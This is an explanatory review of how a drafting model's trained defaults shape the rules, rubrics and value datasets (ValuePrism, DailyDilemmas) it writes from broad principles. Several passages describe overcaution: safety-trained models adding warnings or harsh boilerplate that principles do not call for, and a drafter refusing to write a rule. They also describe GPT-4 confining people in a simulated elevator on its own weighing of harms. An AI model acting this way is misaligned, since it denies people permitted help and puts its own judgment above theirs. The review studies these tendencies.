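# How a drafting model's trained defaults shape the rules it writes from broad principles

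## How a model turns a principle into rules, and where its own defaults enter

Developers of AI systems often start from a *principle*, which is a broad statement of what a system should do or value, such as "be honest" or "respect people's privacy". A principle leaves many cases undecided, so before developers can use it to train or judge a system, someone has to work out what it requires in particular kinds of case. Language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text, now often do this work. A developer gives the model a few principles, and the model writes pages of detailed rules, scoring criteria or worked examples. Where the principles leave a matter open, the model still has to write something, and what it writes comes partly from its own training. Nothing in the finished pages marks which parts came from the principles and which came from the model's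 habits.

The *drafting model* is the language model that writes the rules, and the *applying model* is the one that uses them to decide cases. One model can do both jobs. A *constitution* is a written list of principles or rules that developers use to train, guide or judge an AI model. A *sub-rule* is a more specific instruction that applies a principle to a kind of case. A *rubric* is a checklist of criteria for scoring a response. A *rulebook* is the set of all the sub-rules, rubric items and examples that a drafter writes from a set of principles. A *trained default* is what a model tends to write when its instructions leave the matter open.

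### Why principles need expanding

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model answers a risky request, a copy of the model criticizes the answer against one randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites it. Later, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and those choices guide further training. Both the criticism and the comparison depend on how the model interprets the principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model told to minimize harm may count only physical injury, or may include damage to feelings and reputation, and may switch between the two readings unpredictably.

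They also describe a dialogue in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, ran an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. After being told of a lockdown over a deadly virus, the model shut the doors on a couple who wanted to reach the lobby. It let them out only later, reasoning that longer confinement would do more harm than good. Asimov's laws give no way to weigh infection against imprisonment, so the model supplied its own.

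To see how common such gaps are, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and asked five open models whether responses in real chat conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one of the five dissented in more than half of the conversations. The share exceeded 85% for a rule about universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit. The wording of a principle therefore often doesn't determine the verdict, although one dissenter in five is a low threshold for disagreement and the experiment tested models that apply rules rather than draft them.

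Human lawmakers face the same gaps. Legislatures sometimes pass vague statutes on purpose, because vague wording is easier to agree on and adapts better to unforeseen cases. Agencies then write the detailed regulations. Sub-rules for AI similarly move the interpretation from the applying model to the drafter and put it in writing, where people can at least read it, but they do not make it neutral. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the researchers behind Constitutional AI on what happens if a system decides for itself what is "good for humanity". The reading "will necessarily be culture-bound", they wrote, and presumably depends on the text the model learned from. Much the same applies when a drafting model interprets a broad principle.

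### From principle to brief, draft, selection and use

Drafting starts with the principle, which the drafting model receives in a *brief* along with a description of the task, limits on length and format, and often examples to imitate. The model then writes a draft. In selection, a person or another model scores, edits, merges or discards drafts. In use, an applying model reads the surviving text to answer a question, grade an answer or produce training data.

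Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *SPRI*, automated this sequence and ran it separately for each query. They call the output "principles", but each text covers a single query, so it is a sub-rule in the sense above. For one experiment, they told Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to act as an expert at providing principles and to write no more than 128 words. The prompt included a sample principle against discrimination by gender, age or socioeconomic status, and six worked examples on subjects such as disability and careers, sex education, and how to greet a client from Saudi Arabia. Another model, Prometheus-2-8x7B, scored each draft from 1 to 5 for usefulness, and Llama revised it until the score reached 4 or four rounds had passed. Llama then answered the query under the finished text, Prometheus graded the answer against that text, and the researchers used the answers to train other models.

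One query was "Is it true that if you don't exercise your body will become weaker?" The answer already in the dataset explained that muscle, bone and endurance decline. The SPRI text added a warning against "ableist or ageist stereotypes", and three of the five sentences in the final answer dealt with disability, aging and inclusion. This emphasis could be a trained default of Llama's, or it could come from the brief, whose sample principle mentions age and whose first worked example concerns disability and warns of "negative stereotypes". Either could also explain why the word "stereotypes" appears in four of the six texts that Zhan and colleagues print from this experiment, including those on life in Arizona and on the term "global warming". The researchers tested SPRI without worked examples only on other tasks, and they scored the quality of the results without counting themes.

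A drafting model can also write rubrics. In one test item, a model had to translate a French sentence into English after seeing two examples of French translated into German. The human-written rubric focused on this conflict between the instruction and the examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a rubric that called for accurate, grammatical English and left out the conflict. It probably misunderstood the purpose of the item, so the omission is weak evidence about its values. Such rubrics are still useful. When GPT-4o-mini graded responses with SPRI rubrics, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.47, compared with 0.38 with a generic instruction and 0.55 with human-written rubrics.

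An omission in a rubric has a definite cost. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the score of a response *y* to a prompt *x* as a weighted sum over the criteria *c*₁ to *c*ₖ:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁·*s*(*c*₁, *x*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ·*s*(*c*ₖ, *x*, *y*)

Here *s* is the score on one criterion and *w* is its weight. Training pushes a model toward responses with a high total. Whoever drafts the rubric chooses the criteria and often the weights, and any consideration the drafter leaves out effectively has a weight of zero.

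A drafting model may also attach values to situations, as GPT-4 did for the 2023 ValuePrism dataset. Each value, right or duty has a *valence*, meaning it supports the action, opposes it, or does either depending on context. The model may instead invent test cases, which are short scenarios with a verdict attached, and choose the people, the setting and the stakes.

### How training gives a model defaults

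A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and some of the associations it learns persist through later training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which are built on existing language models and score responses so that other models can learn from the scores. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

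Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models across 54 prompts and found that those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained models showed the same split. Models with these different leanings might expand a principle about personal choice quite differently, but the study didn't test this, and rankings of single words are limited evidence of how a model would write a page of rules.

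Supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining and trains the model to imitate sample answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular sets of samples and tracked their stances on contested topics. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a small Llama model's average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of neutrality barely changed and that of support for immigration rose by 0.15. The researchers suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5's tendency to give refusal-style answers.

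Safety training uses similar methods, with samples and scores that favor declining, warning or redirecting when a request looks dangerous. The model can carry this habit into cases that don't call for it. Shan and Shao note that when developers pushed Constitutional AI training too far, the models produced boilerplate and overly harsh responses. A drafting model trained this way may add a warning to a sub-rule when the principle gives no reason for one.

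In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage rarely changed the stances set by fine-tuning, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When the data favor one view, training can amplify it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed the survey answers of two demographic groups in proportions from 0 to 100% and trained models on each mixture. On questions covered in training, the models chose the larger group's answers more often than its share of the data would predict. The effect weakened when a model reasoned before answering. Smaller models trained on these models' answers picked up the same preferences, even when the answers contained no explicit opinion questions. Developers often train one model on another's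 output, so one model's default could spread to many drafting models.

### An invented example

In an invented case, three drafting models receive the principle "respect people's right to make their own choices" and the same brief. Each must write a sub-rule for a person with diabetes who asks about keeping a religious fast.

- Drafter A: "Advise the person to see a doctor before fasting. Then answer general questions, and leave the decision to them."
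- Drafter B: "Explain how a fast can affect blood sugar and how people manage the risk. Leave the decision to the person, and mention that a doctor can adjust their medication."
- Drafter C: "Ask what the fast means to the person and their family. Help them reach a decision that the household can support, and give health information as needed."

All three are defensible readings of the principle, but they would lead an applying model to hold rather different conversations. Drafter C includes the family, who do not appear in the principle. Drafter A omits how people manage the risk, and hedges by limiting the applying model to "general questions". Drafters A and B include many of the same elements but rank them differently. A fourth model might refuse to write any rule about fasting with diabetes, which would leave the applying model to use its own default.

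Most of this happens in the draft, but defaults can also act at other steps. If a model helps write the brief, its defaults enter before drafting starts. A model that selects among drafts may favor the one that puts the doctor at the top because its own training rewarded such answers. The model that applies the rules has to decide how much information "as needed" covers.

### Telling the sources of difference apart

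These three drafts alone are not enough evidence that A came from a model with heavy safety training or that C came from one with a more communal outlook. Part of the difference comes from gaps that any drafter, human or machine, would have to fill. The principle sets no order between information and referral and is vague about whose choice counts, so three nurses with the same brief might well write the same three rules. A habit counts as the model's own only to the extent that it differs from what people would write.

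A comparison with human answers is often missing. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them. The river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, so its frequency may not be a machine habit. The researchers gathered human answers in a small pilot but set them aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

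*Run-to-run variation* is the difference between drafts that one model writes from the same brief. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model could produce A today and B tomorrow. A *model signature* is a tendency that sets one drafting model apart from others given the same brief. To find one, a researcher needs many drafts from each model and must check that drafts from different models differ more than drafts from the same model do. The researcher must also keep the brief fixed, because a new worked example or a tighter word limit can change a draft.

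*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models in this way on 279 open-ended questions, with at least 30 responses per model to each question. By a standard numerical measure of overall meaning, two responses from the same model were 0.10 apart on average, two from different models 0.18, and two chosen at random 0.90. The gap was wider for the use of headings, with distances of 0.08 within a model and 0.40 between models. The models were most distinctive in form: headings, wording, and how a response opens and closes. But the measure of meaning is coarse and agreed only moderately with human judgments. It might well treat drafts A and B as near-duplicates, since both cover the same topics.

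Qiu and colleagues also compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five families of open models. On most measures that changed, each model's outputs became more consistent and more distinct from other models' outputs, which should make signatures easier to detect. In two open training pipelines, many of the models' distinctive habits of form appeared during supervised fine-tuning, while preference training made the content of their answers more similar.

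Such convergence matters because it may reflect *shared skew*, a tendency common to all the drafting models, which comparing them with each other cannot reveal. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on open-ended queries and reported strikingly similar responses across them. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the size of the effect. Depending on the method, they found that 20 to 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's similarity threshold because they answered the same prompt. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but without human answers for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether it is a skew.

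Drafts may share a skew toward the outlook of *WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations, the groups that dominate psychological research. This skew might explain a gap in the invented drafts. Many religious traditions excuse people from fasting if it would endanger their health, and a believer might want to ask a religious authority before asking a doctor. None of the three drafts mentions this, so comparing A, B and C would not reveal the gap, but a draft by someone who keeps religious fasts probably would.

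## ValuePrism: values, rights and duties written by GPT-4

ValuePrism is a dataset of about 218,000 values, rights and duties, each linked to one of 31,000 short descriptions of something a person might do. People wrote the descriptions, and GPT-4 wrote nearly everything else. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) say they built it to explore how well a language model could represent the many values that bear on a decision. It is an early large-scale example of a drafting model choosing which considerations matter in a situation. The researchers also asked hundreds of people what they thought of GPT-4's choices.

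OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has since replaced it several times, so its habits may differ from those of a current drafting model. The dataset still matters because researchers have continued to use it to train and score newer models. It is unrelated to a set of 50 medical cases, also called ValuePrism, that *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) introduced.

### How GPT-4 wrote the dataset

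The situations came from Delphi, a public demonstration of a model that gave moral judgments on whatever visitors typed in. Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million submissions from 2021 to 2023. They used a smaller language model, Flan-T5, to discard those that weren't actions or were unrelated to morality, and a keyword filter to remove questions. They also cut back the large share of toxic and sexual submissions, which left 31,000 situations.

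These situations reflect what people like to ask a machine that answers moral questions. The largest cluster, with 732 situations, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Another 77 are about killing or saving mosquitoes, and 68 are versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several. If "survival" appears often in the dataset, that may be because visitors asked about stealing bread rather than because of any habit of GPT-4's.

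For each situation, GPT-4 had to generate "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", even if they conflicted. The prompt defined values as goods or ideals that people pursue, rights as claims against others or society, and duties as moral obligations. GPT-4 also had to explain each item in one to three sentences and label its valence. If nothing applied, it could write "N/A".

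The prompt included no request for a ranking, mentioned no culture, religion or community, and did not specify which "people" GPT-4 should have in mind. GPT-4 had to decide whose values to list, and its trained defaults could affect that choice. But the prompt also leaned toward certain ideas. It gave happiness, well-being, justice and freedom as examples of values, and it had GPT-4 sort duties into "perfect" ones, owed to a particular person, and "imperfect" ones, owed to nobody in particular, a distinction familiar from Immanuel Kant's ethics. The researchers later dropped those labels. If well-being and justice appear often in the dataset, the prompt may be part of the reason, but with only one prompt there is no way to tell how large a part.

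GPT-4 wrote 97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties, or about seven items per situation, at a cost of $1,043.80. Only 4,200 of the values are distinct, so each appears about 23 times on average. The duties are more varied, with 12,800 distinct ones that each appear about six times on average. The table shows three of the ten entries that Sorensen and colleagues printed, which they picked at random after excluding offensive ones.

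| Situation | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing for eating | Survival; well-being; right to food; duty to survive | Security; justice; right to property; duty to respect others' property; duty to uphold the law | None |
| Gifting a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf | Generosity | Empathy; right to education; duty to consider others' needs; duty to use resources wisely | Inclusivity |
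| Marrying a woman with a nice personality | Happiness; compatibility; respect; autonomy | None | Duty to family |

The entry on the speaker shows why researchers might want such a model as a drafter. GPT-4 recognized that deaf students might get little from a speaker, although the visitor hadn't pointed this out. The entry on marriage is harder to place culturally. It treats the choice of a spouse as a personal right but includes a duty to make sure both families respect the partner, which a strictly individualist drafter would probably have left out.

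### Two validation studies with different results

In the first study, three workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked GPT-4's output for each of 3,000 situations, about a tenth of the dataset. All three judged 91% of the items good and 87% of the valence labels correct. The workers could also tick a box to report a missing value, right or duty, but did so only 0.35% of the time.

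The standard for approval was low. A good item had to be relevant, sensible and reasonable, and workers were told to consider whether someone else could find it reasonable even if they themselves disagreed. They were also told that it was fine to come across no bad examples. This is a fair way to check that GPT-4's items made sense, but it can't show whether the lists favor one outlook, because every item on a one-sided list may be reasonable.

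The workers also rarely objected to the same items. Individually, they approved 97% of them. If their objections had fallen at random, all three would have approved about 91% of the items (0.97³), which is what the researchers found. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.04. Sorensen and colleagues rightly note that kappa tends to be low when almost all the answers are the same. Even so, the study is little help in finding the weak items.

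For the second study, the researchers recruited about 613 people in the United States through CloudResearch, a service that can target demographic groups. They collected 31,000 answers about 683 items from 100 situations. This time they asked whether respondents *personally* agreed with each claim, and on average respondents agreed 81% of the time. They also asked whether the claims left out any of the respondents' own opinions or perspectives, and respondents reported an omission 30% of the time.

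The two approval rates are compatible, since a person can find a claim reasonable and still reject it. The figures for missing perspectives are much further apart, probably mostly because of how the question was asked. The Mechanical Turk workers had an optional box at the end of a long checking task, while the CloudResearch respondents were asked directly and given space to answer. The researchers also counted answers generously in the second study. Many respondents wrote only "Yes", or something like "do what is correct", which doesn't fit into a list of values, rights and duties. GPT-4 therefore probably left out something specific less than 30% of the time, but almost certainly more than 0.35%.

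In both studies, people saw GPT-4's list before they thought about what might be missing, and it's easier to approve a list than to notice a gap in one. In a stronger test, people from different backgrounds would have written their own lists first. The researchers judged that hiring people to write a whole dataset would cost too much, but a few hundred human lists would have been enough for a comparison. They report only an informal impression that GPT-4's lists covered a wider range than their own but were less accurate.

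*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a way to state what is missing. Let *H* be the set of viewpoints that people actually support on a question and *M* the set that a model generates. Then:

coverage = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

validity = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M*|

Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's viewpoints that people support. A researcher needs both numbers because a model can raise its coverage by writing more, including views that nobody holds. The 91% and the 81% are rough estimates of validity. For ValuePrism, nobody collected *H* independently of GPT-4's lists, so coverage is unknown.

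The request for "any and all" values also encouraged GPT-4 to include tenuous ones. For "tipping to your landlord", it suggested that tenants might have a duty of gratitude, and 8% of respondents agreed. For "killing a potato to save a frog", it suggested that the act might show a lack of respect for nature, and 24% agreed.

### What the demographic comparison can show

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the answers differed by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity or education. Two of their 32 tests reached the usual threshold for significance: men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely. Chance alone would produce one or two such results, and neither was still significant after correcting for the number of tests.

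This null result is evidence against large differences in overall agreement between the bigger groups. Liberals agreed with 83% of the claims, for example, and conservatives with 80%. But the two groups may have agreed with different claims. If liberals rejected one fifth of a list and conservatives rejected a different fifth, both groups would score 80%.

Liberals and conservatives disagreed sharply on some items. For "giving people things for free", GPT-4 wrote that people should perhaps earn what they receive. Eight of 9 conservatives agreed, compared with 4 of 16 liberals. For helping a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, when federal law punished people who sheltered those escaping slavery, it listed a duty to protect life. Sixteen of 17 liberals agreed, compared with 7 of 17 conservatives. On redistributing rich people's land, 11 of 14 liberals and none of 3 conservatives accepted an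 argument from efficiency. The researchers picked these items because they had the largest gaps, and among 683 items, chance might produce one or two gaps as wide as the one over the fugitive. The examples show how disagreements can cancel out in an average, but not how often this happened.

The study provides even less evidence about smaller groups, since its respondents included two Muslims, three Hindus and seven Buddhists. The 35 bisexual respondents reported missing perspectives 57% of the time, compared with 29% for straight respondents. A large gap picked out from dozens of subgroups after the fact is poor evidence of a real difference, but it suggests how much the overall tests could have missed. All the respondents lived in the United States, so the results don't show whether GPT-4's lists would satisfy people in Lagos or Jakarta. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say they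 hope to extend the study to other countries.

### How Kaleido inherits GPT-4's choices

Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, a family of smaller open models built on Flan-T5. Given a situation, Kaleido can generate a value, right or duty, explain how it relates to the action, predict whether it counts for or against the action, and score its relevance. Kaleido learned all four tasks from GPT-4's output.

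The relevance task shows most clearly how one model's default can pass to another. The researchers labeled its training examples automatically. An item counted as relevant to a situation if GPT-4 had written it for that situation, and as irrelevant if the researchers had taken it from GPT-4's list for a different one. If GPT-4 had left religious duties out of its lists about marriage, Kaleido's training data would have paired the two only in examples labeled irrelevant. The researchers acknowledge that the task is closer to predicting what GPT-4 would have written than what people find relevant.

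To test how closely Kaleido's relevance scores match the share of people who call an item relevant, the researchers collected 18 human judgments for each of about 700 items. The correlation was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size, and the largest model had the lowest. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation. However, GPT-4 had written all of these items for the situations they were paired with, and people found most of them relevant. With so little variation to predict, even a good score would correlate weakly. A test that included plainly irrelevant items would probably show a higher correlation.

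The relevance scores can affect decisions. The researchers show how to combine Kaleido's output into a single verdict on an action *a*:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *R*(*v*|*a*) × *V*(*v*|*a*)

Here *v* is each value, right or duty that Kaleido generates, *R* is its relevance, and the *V* on the right is its valence. Relevance works like the weights in a rubric, so a consideration that GPT-4 seldom wrote will tend to count for little. A user can inspect the weights and set any of them to zero, which is an advantage over asking a model for only a verdict. But the user has to notice that a value is missing before adding it.

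In comparisons on 200 situations, people preferred the lists from the largest version of Kaleido to GPT-4's 58.3% of the time. Judges tended to favor longer lists. When the researchers set a mid-sized version to produce about 11 items, it beat GPT-4 on coverage 86.1% of the time, but with five items it won only 27.4% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, however, won only 39.5% of the time in the 200-situation comparison, despite writing longer lists than GPT-4. The researchers had also tuned Kaleido's filters so that its lists overlapped as much as possible with GPT-4's. The judges rated the quality of the lists, not which values each model favored, so their preferences don't show whether Kaleido departed from GPT-4's defaults or whether each model favors a distinctive set of values.

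Kaleido learned something about human disagreement. When its values for a scenario conflicted, the scenario was more likely to be marked as ambiguous or controversial in other datasets. So what it learned from GPT-4 includes real information about people as well as GPT-4's habits, and the two are hard to separate.

GPT-4's lists have since become a standard for other models. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) measured how many of the dataset's values a model mentioned in its responses, and treated GPT-4's valence labels as the correct answers in a classification test. A model that added a value missing from the list would gain nothing, and one that gave a different label would lose points, even if there was a good reason for the difference.

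In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used the dataset to train models to present several viewpoints at once. They rewarded a model for matching a set of reference perspectives and for avoiding repetition. They describe the original perspectives as machine-generated and later reviewed by humans, but elsewhere call them "human reference perspectives". The Mechanical Turk workers had checked only a tenth of the dataset. After training, a small model's average score for covering the references rose from 16.6 to 46.7. Part of that gain presumably reflects closer agreement with what GPT-4 wrote in 2023, although the researchers also report good results on a separate benchmark.

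Fu and colleagues first had to remove redundant perspectives from the data. Only 48.0% of the samples were free of them, although Sorensen and colleagues had reported no known redundancies. The cleanup raised the figure to 90.8%. Language models helped decide which perspectives were duplicates and wrote new ones where a situation had fewer than five, so the resulting references contain the defaults of at least one more drafting model.

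### Is the dataset Western or cautious?

Sorensen and colleagues warn that relying on GPT-4 risks "introducing the majority's bias" and limiting the data to the values of certain majority groups. They don't call the bias Western or measure it, so their warning gives good reason to suspect a skew but doesn't establish one. They don't discuss bias inherited from GPT-4 in the datasheet, a standard form that documents how a dataset was made and its purpose. They describe the data as a picture of the values in GPT-4 "(although not other LLMs)" and don't claim that it is fully representative. Later work on model-written dilemmas, such as DailyDilemmas, and comparisons with surveys from many countries test for Western values more directly.

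The dataset's main themes don't settle the matter. The researchers grouped similar values, rights and duties and listed the ten largest clusters. The two largest were promoting welfare, with 177 examples, and ensuring safety, with 158. Respect for autonomy had 87, duties to family 83, the right to property 81, and duties to the community 69, so family and community are about as prominent as autonomy and property. These counts are tiny next to the dataset's 218,000 items and probably reflect different wordings, not how often GPT-4 used each idea.

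ValuePrism's match with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights looks like stronger evidence of its breadth. The researchers extracted 41 rights from the declaration, used a language model to find the 20 closest rights in ValuePrism for each, and checked them by hand. They found a match for 40 of the 41 (97.5%). The exception was protection from arbitrary interference with privacy, family, home and reputation, which is odd because one of the dataset entries they print includes a "right to privacy".

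The test is weak evidence of cultural breadth for several reasons. It counts a right as present if GPT-4 wrote it even once among 49,000 entries. Some of the matches are loose, such as the researchers' pairing of the right to an international order in which human rights can be realized with "the right to freedom". Their prompt had also given GPT-4 several of the rights as examples, including education, free speech and freedom from slavery. GPT-4 almost certainly encountered the declaration many times in training, so it may have reproduced a famous text. Because the declaration mostly lists what individuals can claim, a dataset could match all of it without mentioning honor, ritual purity or obligations to ancestors.

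It is also unclear whether GPT-4 leaned toward caution. A cautious drafter might find more reasons against actions than for them, but Sorensen and colleagues publish no overall count of supporting and opposing items. *Modular Pluralism* provides partial evidence. On a test with only supporting and opposing items, one version of Meta's Llama-2-13B got 34.3% right, but scored 51.5% when both labels counted equally. That pattern fits a model that gave the same answer almost every time, which would make one label about twice as common as the other in the test, but the published scores don't show which. Even a full count would need to be compared with human judgments, since people judging a collection full of theft and killing would also raise many objections.

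Kaleido's sample outputs give mixed evidence of caution. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido listed six considerations against the action and only one in favor. One of the six was the duty to follow traffic laws, although driving at the speed limit is legal. But for "showing my blind child a picture", it raised no objection and suggested that the picture would let the child "view the world through new eyes". The researchers also gave Kaleido ten plainly good actions, such as making a friend smile, and ten plainly bad ones, such as genocide. It found nothing against the good actions or in favor of the bad ones. So it doesn't object to everything, but caution would be more likely to appear in ordinary choices that carry some risk, which nobody tested systematically.

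Better evidence for the majority bias that the researchers warned about comes from other models. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from an advice forum on Reddit, along with readers' judgments and reasons. They asked ten language models to judge the same dilemmas and used Kaleido to extract the values from both the people's and the models' reasons. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of the people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, so the models mostly repeated the values most popular with people and neglected the rest.

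A drafting model with this habit would write lists that most readers approve of but that leave out what a minority cares about, which would fit both validation studies. But the models in this study were explaining their own verdicts, while GPT-4 was told to list every value that might be relevant, which should have made its lists broader. Russo and colleagues also measured the gap with Kaleido, a tool trained on GPT-4's output. Kaleido may sort a model's tidy prose into a few standard values more easily than it sorts Reddit comments, which would exaggerate the gap.

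Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the cultural criticism more explicit in *VISPA*. They argue that existing methods for representing many viewpoints are biased and under-represent some values, including those of non-WEIRD moral traditions. Their own list of 31 values includes face (a person's standing in the eyes of others), karma, honor, spirituality, Confucianism, and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity. They criticize earlier work in general without mentioning ValuePrism as an example, and they use it as one of their benchmarks. They don't count how often such values appear in ValuePrism, so a gap there is likely but unmeasured.

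For each scenario, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to select the six most relevant of the 31 values, and some of the values they had added were rarely chosen. In the tests that called for a range of viewpoints, the model selected harmfulness in 66% of scenarios, Confucianism in 22%, karma in 15%, spirituality in 2.5%, and face and Ubuntu in less than 1% each. The scenarios, all in English, may seldom have called for the less common values. The model may also have missed cases where they applied, in which case its own defaults excluded values that the researchers had added.

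## Western values in model-written dilemmas and in tests by country

For ValuePrism, GPT-4 listed the values at stake in situations that people had written. For DailyDilemmas, a dataset of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, GPT-4 also wrote the situations. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) counted the values GPT-4 had included in the dilemmas and interpreted the imbalances as a sign of the model's own bias. The counts are clear enough, but it is harder to tell whether the imbalances reflect GPT-4's own bias and whether that bias is Western.

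### How GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas

Chiu and colleagues started from Social Chemistry, a collection of short descriptions of actions that draws on Reddit posts. They picked actions that people were likely to disagree about. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a background sentence, a complication, and a question with two possible answers. It turned "When you don't like a certain food, eating it" into a dilemma about a dinner guest whose friend has worked hard on a dish that the guest dislikes. The guest can eat it anyway or admit to disliking it.

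GPT-4 then wrote a short story about what might go wrong after each choice. The guest who eats gets food poisoning, and the guest who refuses hurts the friend's feelings. Finally, it listed everyone affected, assigned each of them "fundamental human values" and gave reasons. It linked eating the dish to respect for others' effort, for example, and refusing it to honesty and authenticity. Unlike the prompt for ValuePrism, these prompts contained no sample values, so GPT-4 was less constrained in choosing which values to name.

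It wrote more than 50,000 dilemmas in this way. The researchers dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301, and then sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics. The cutoff would remove a value that matters to a small community as readily as an error. Some errors also remain among the 301 values, such as "partner" and "girlfriend".

### What the values leaned toward

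Chiu and colleagues summarized the values by sorting them under five theories. They took two scales from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. One runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as well-being and tolerance. The other runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. More of the dilemmas concerned survival and self-expression than tradition and secularism.

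Fairness had the largest share of dilemmas, 35%, under Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity, which includes spirituality and self-discipline, had the smallest share. Self-esteem accounted for more than 40% of the values under Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Truthfulness accounted for more than 50% of those under Aristotle's virtues, followed by courage at 22% and patience at 12%. Trust was the most common emotion.

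Chiu and colleagues write that these distributions "disclose GPT-4's bias during generation". They add that people in English-speaking countries tend to favor self-expression over survival, so GPT-4 may reflect those countries' preferences. The count doesn't support that inference, because a dilemma about losing a job falls on the survival versus self-expression scale just as one about personal freedom does. GPT-4 wrote more about security and self-expression than about religion and authority, but this doesn't mean that it favored self-expression over security.

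The seeds could explain some of the other leanings. Reddit's users are mostly Western, and questions of ritual or spiritual purity may seldom come up there. But the seeds probably don't explain the emphasis on truthfulness. The researchers print five seeds beside the finished dilemmas. None of the seeds mentions honesty, yet three of the dilemmas are about it. From "staying at a stable job", GPT-4 invented a drug company that hides harmful side effects. From a remark about calling ahead for restaurant reservations, it invented a diner who could lie about an anniversary to get a better table. Five examples are very few, though, and a person asked to turn a restaurant booking into a moral dilemma might also think of a lie.

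The percentages also depend on the five theories. Honesty, transparency and integrity all fit under truthfulness, while compassion and fairness have no obvious place among the nine virtues used, so truthfulness would probably have come out high for any drafting model. The 35% for fairness is less striking given that an even split among the five moral foundations would give each 20%. Because the final dilemmas were sampled equally from 17 topics, "Religion and tradition" supplied 5.9% of them regardless of how often GPT-4 had written about it.

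GPT-4 may also have written about fairness and honesty because people face such dilemmas more often than dilemmas about purity. To see whether the dataset resembled real life, the researchers took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For each post, they used a measure of similarity in meaning to find the three closest dilemmas in the dataset. They then rated the 90 pairs themselves and judged about half of them similar. Their standard was generous, since a dilemma could count if it described what might happen to the writer later or told a similar story from another person's side. In five closely matched posts, about 60% of GPT-4's values also appeared in readers' comments.

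This check is some evidence that the dilemmas are realistic. The researchers searched 1,360 dilemmas for the nearest match to each post, so the check can't show whether GPT-4 wrote about each subject as often as people encounter it. It also can't reveal a Western skew, because both the seeds and the posts came from Reddit. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the posts mostly represent Western viewpoints and that the dataset could inherit GPT-4's Western bias.

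The researchers used only GPT-4 to write the dilemmas because other models available at the time, such as Llama-2-70B, couldn't follow the complex instructions. Without dilemmas from a second model, we can't tell whether the emphasis on truthfulness is specific to GPT-4 or shared by other models. The researchers suggest that it may come from efforts to train honest assistants, which would make it a product of training goals rather than culture. When they asked six models to choose between the two actions in each dilemma, GPT-4-turbo tended to choose truthfulness, while Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B tended to choose against it. Those two models might have written fewer dilemmas about honesty, but a model's choices are only weak evidence of what it would write.

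### Which populations Claude's answers resemble

Surveys provide the human baseline that DailyDilemmas lacks, because people in many countries have answered the same questions. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 55 questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with averages from 90 countries. Pourdavood chose questions on which countries differ most, such as those on homosexuality, religion, male leadership and military rule, so the results provide little evidence about values that most countries share.

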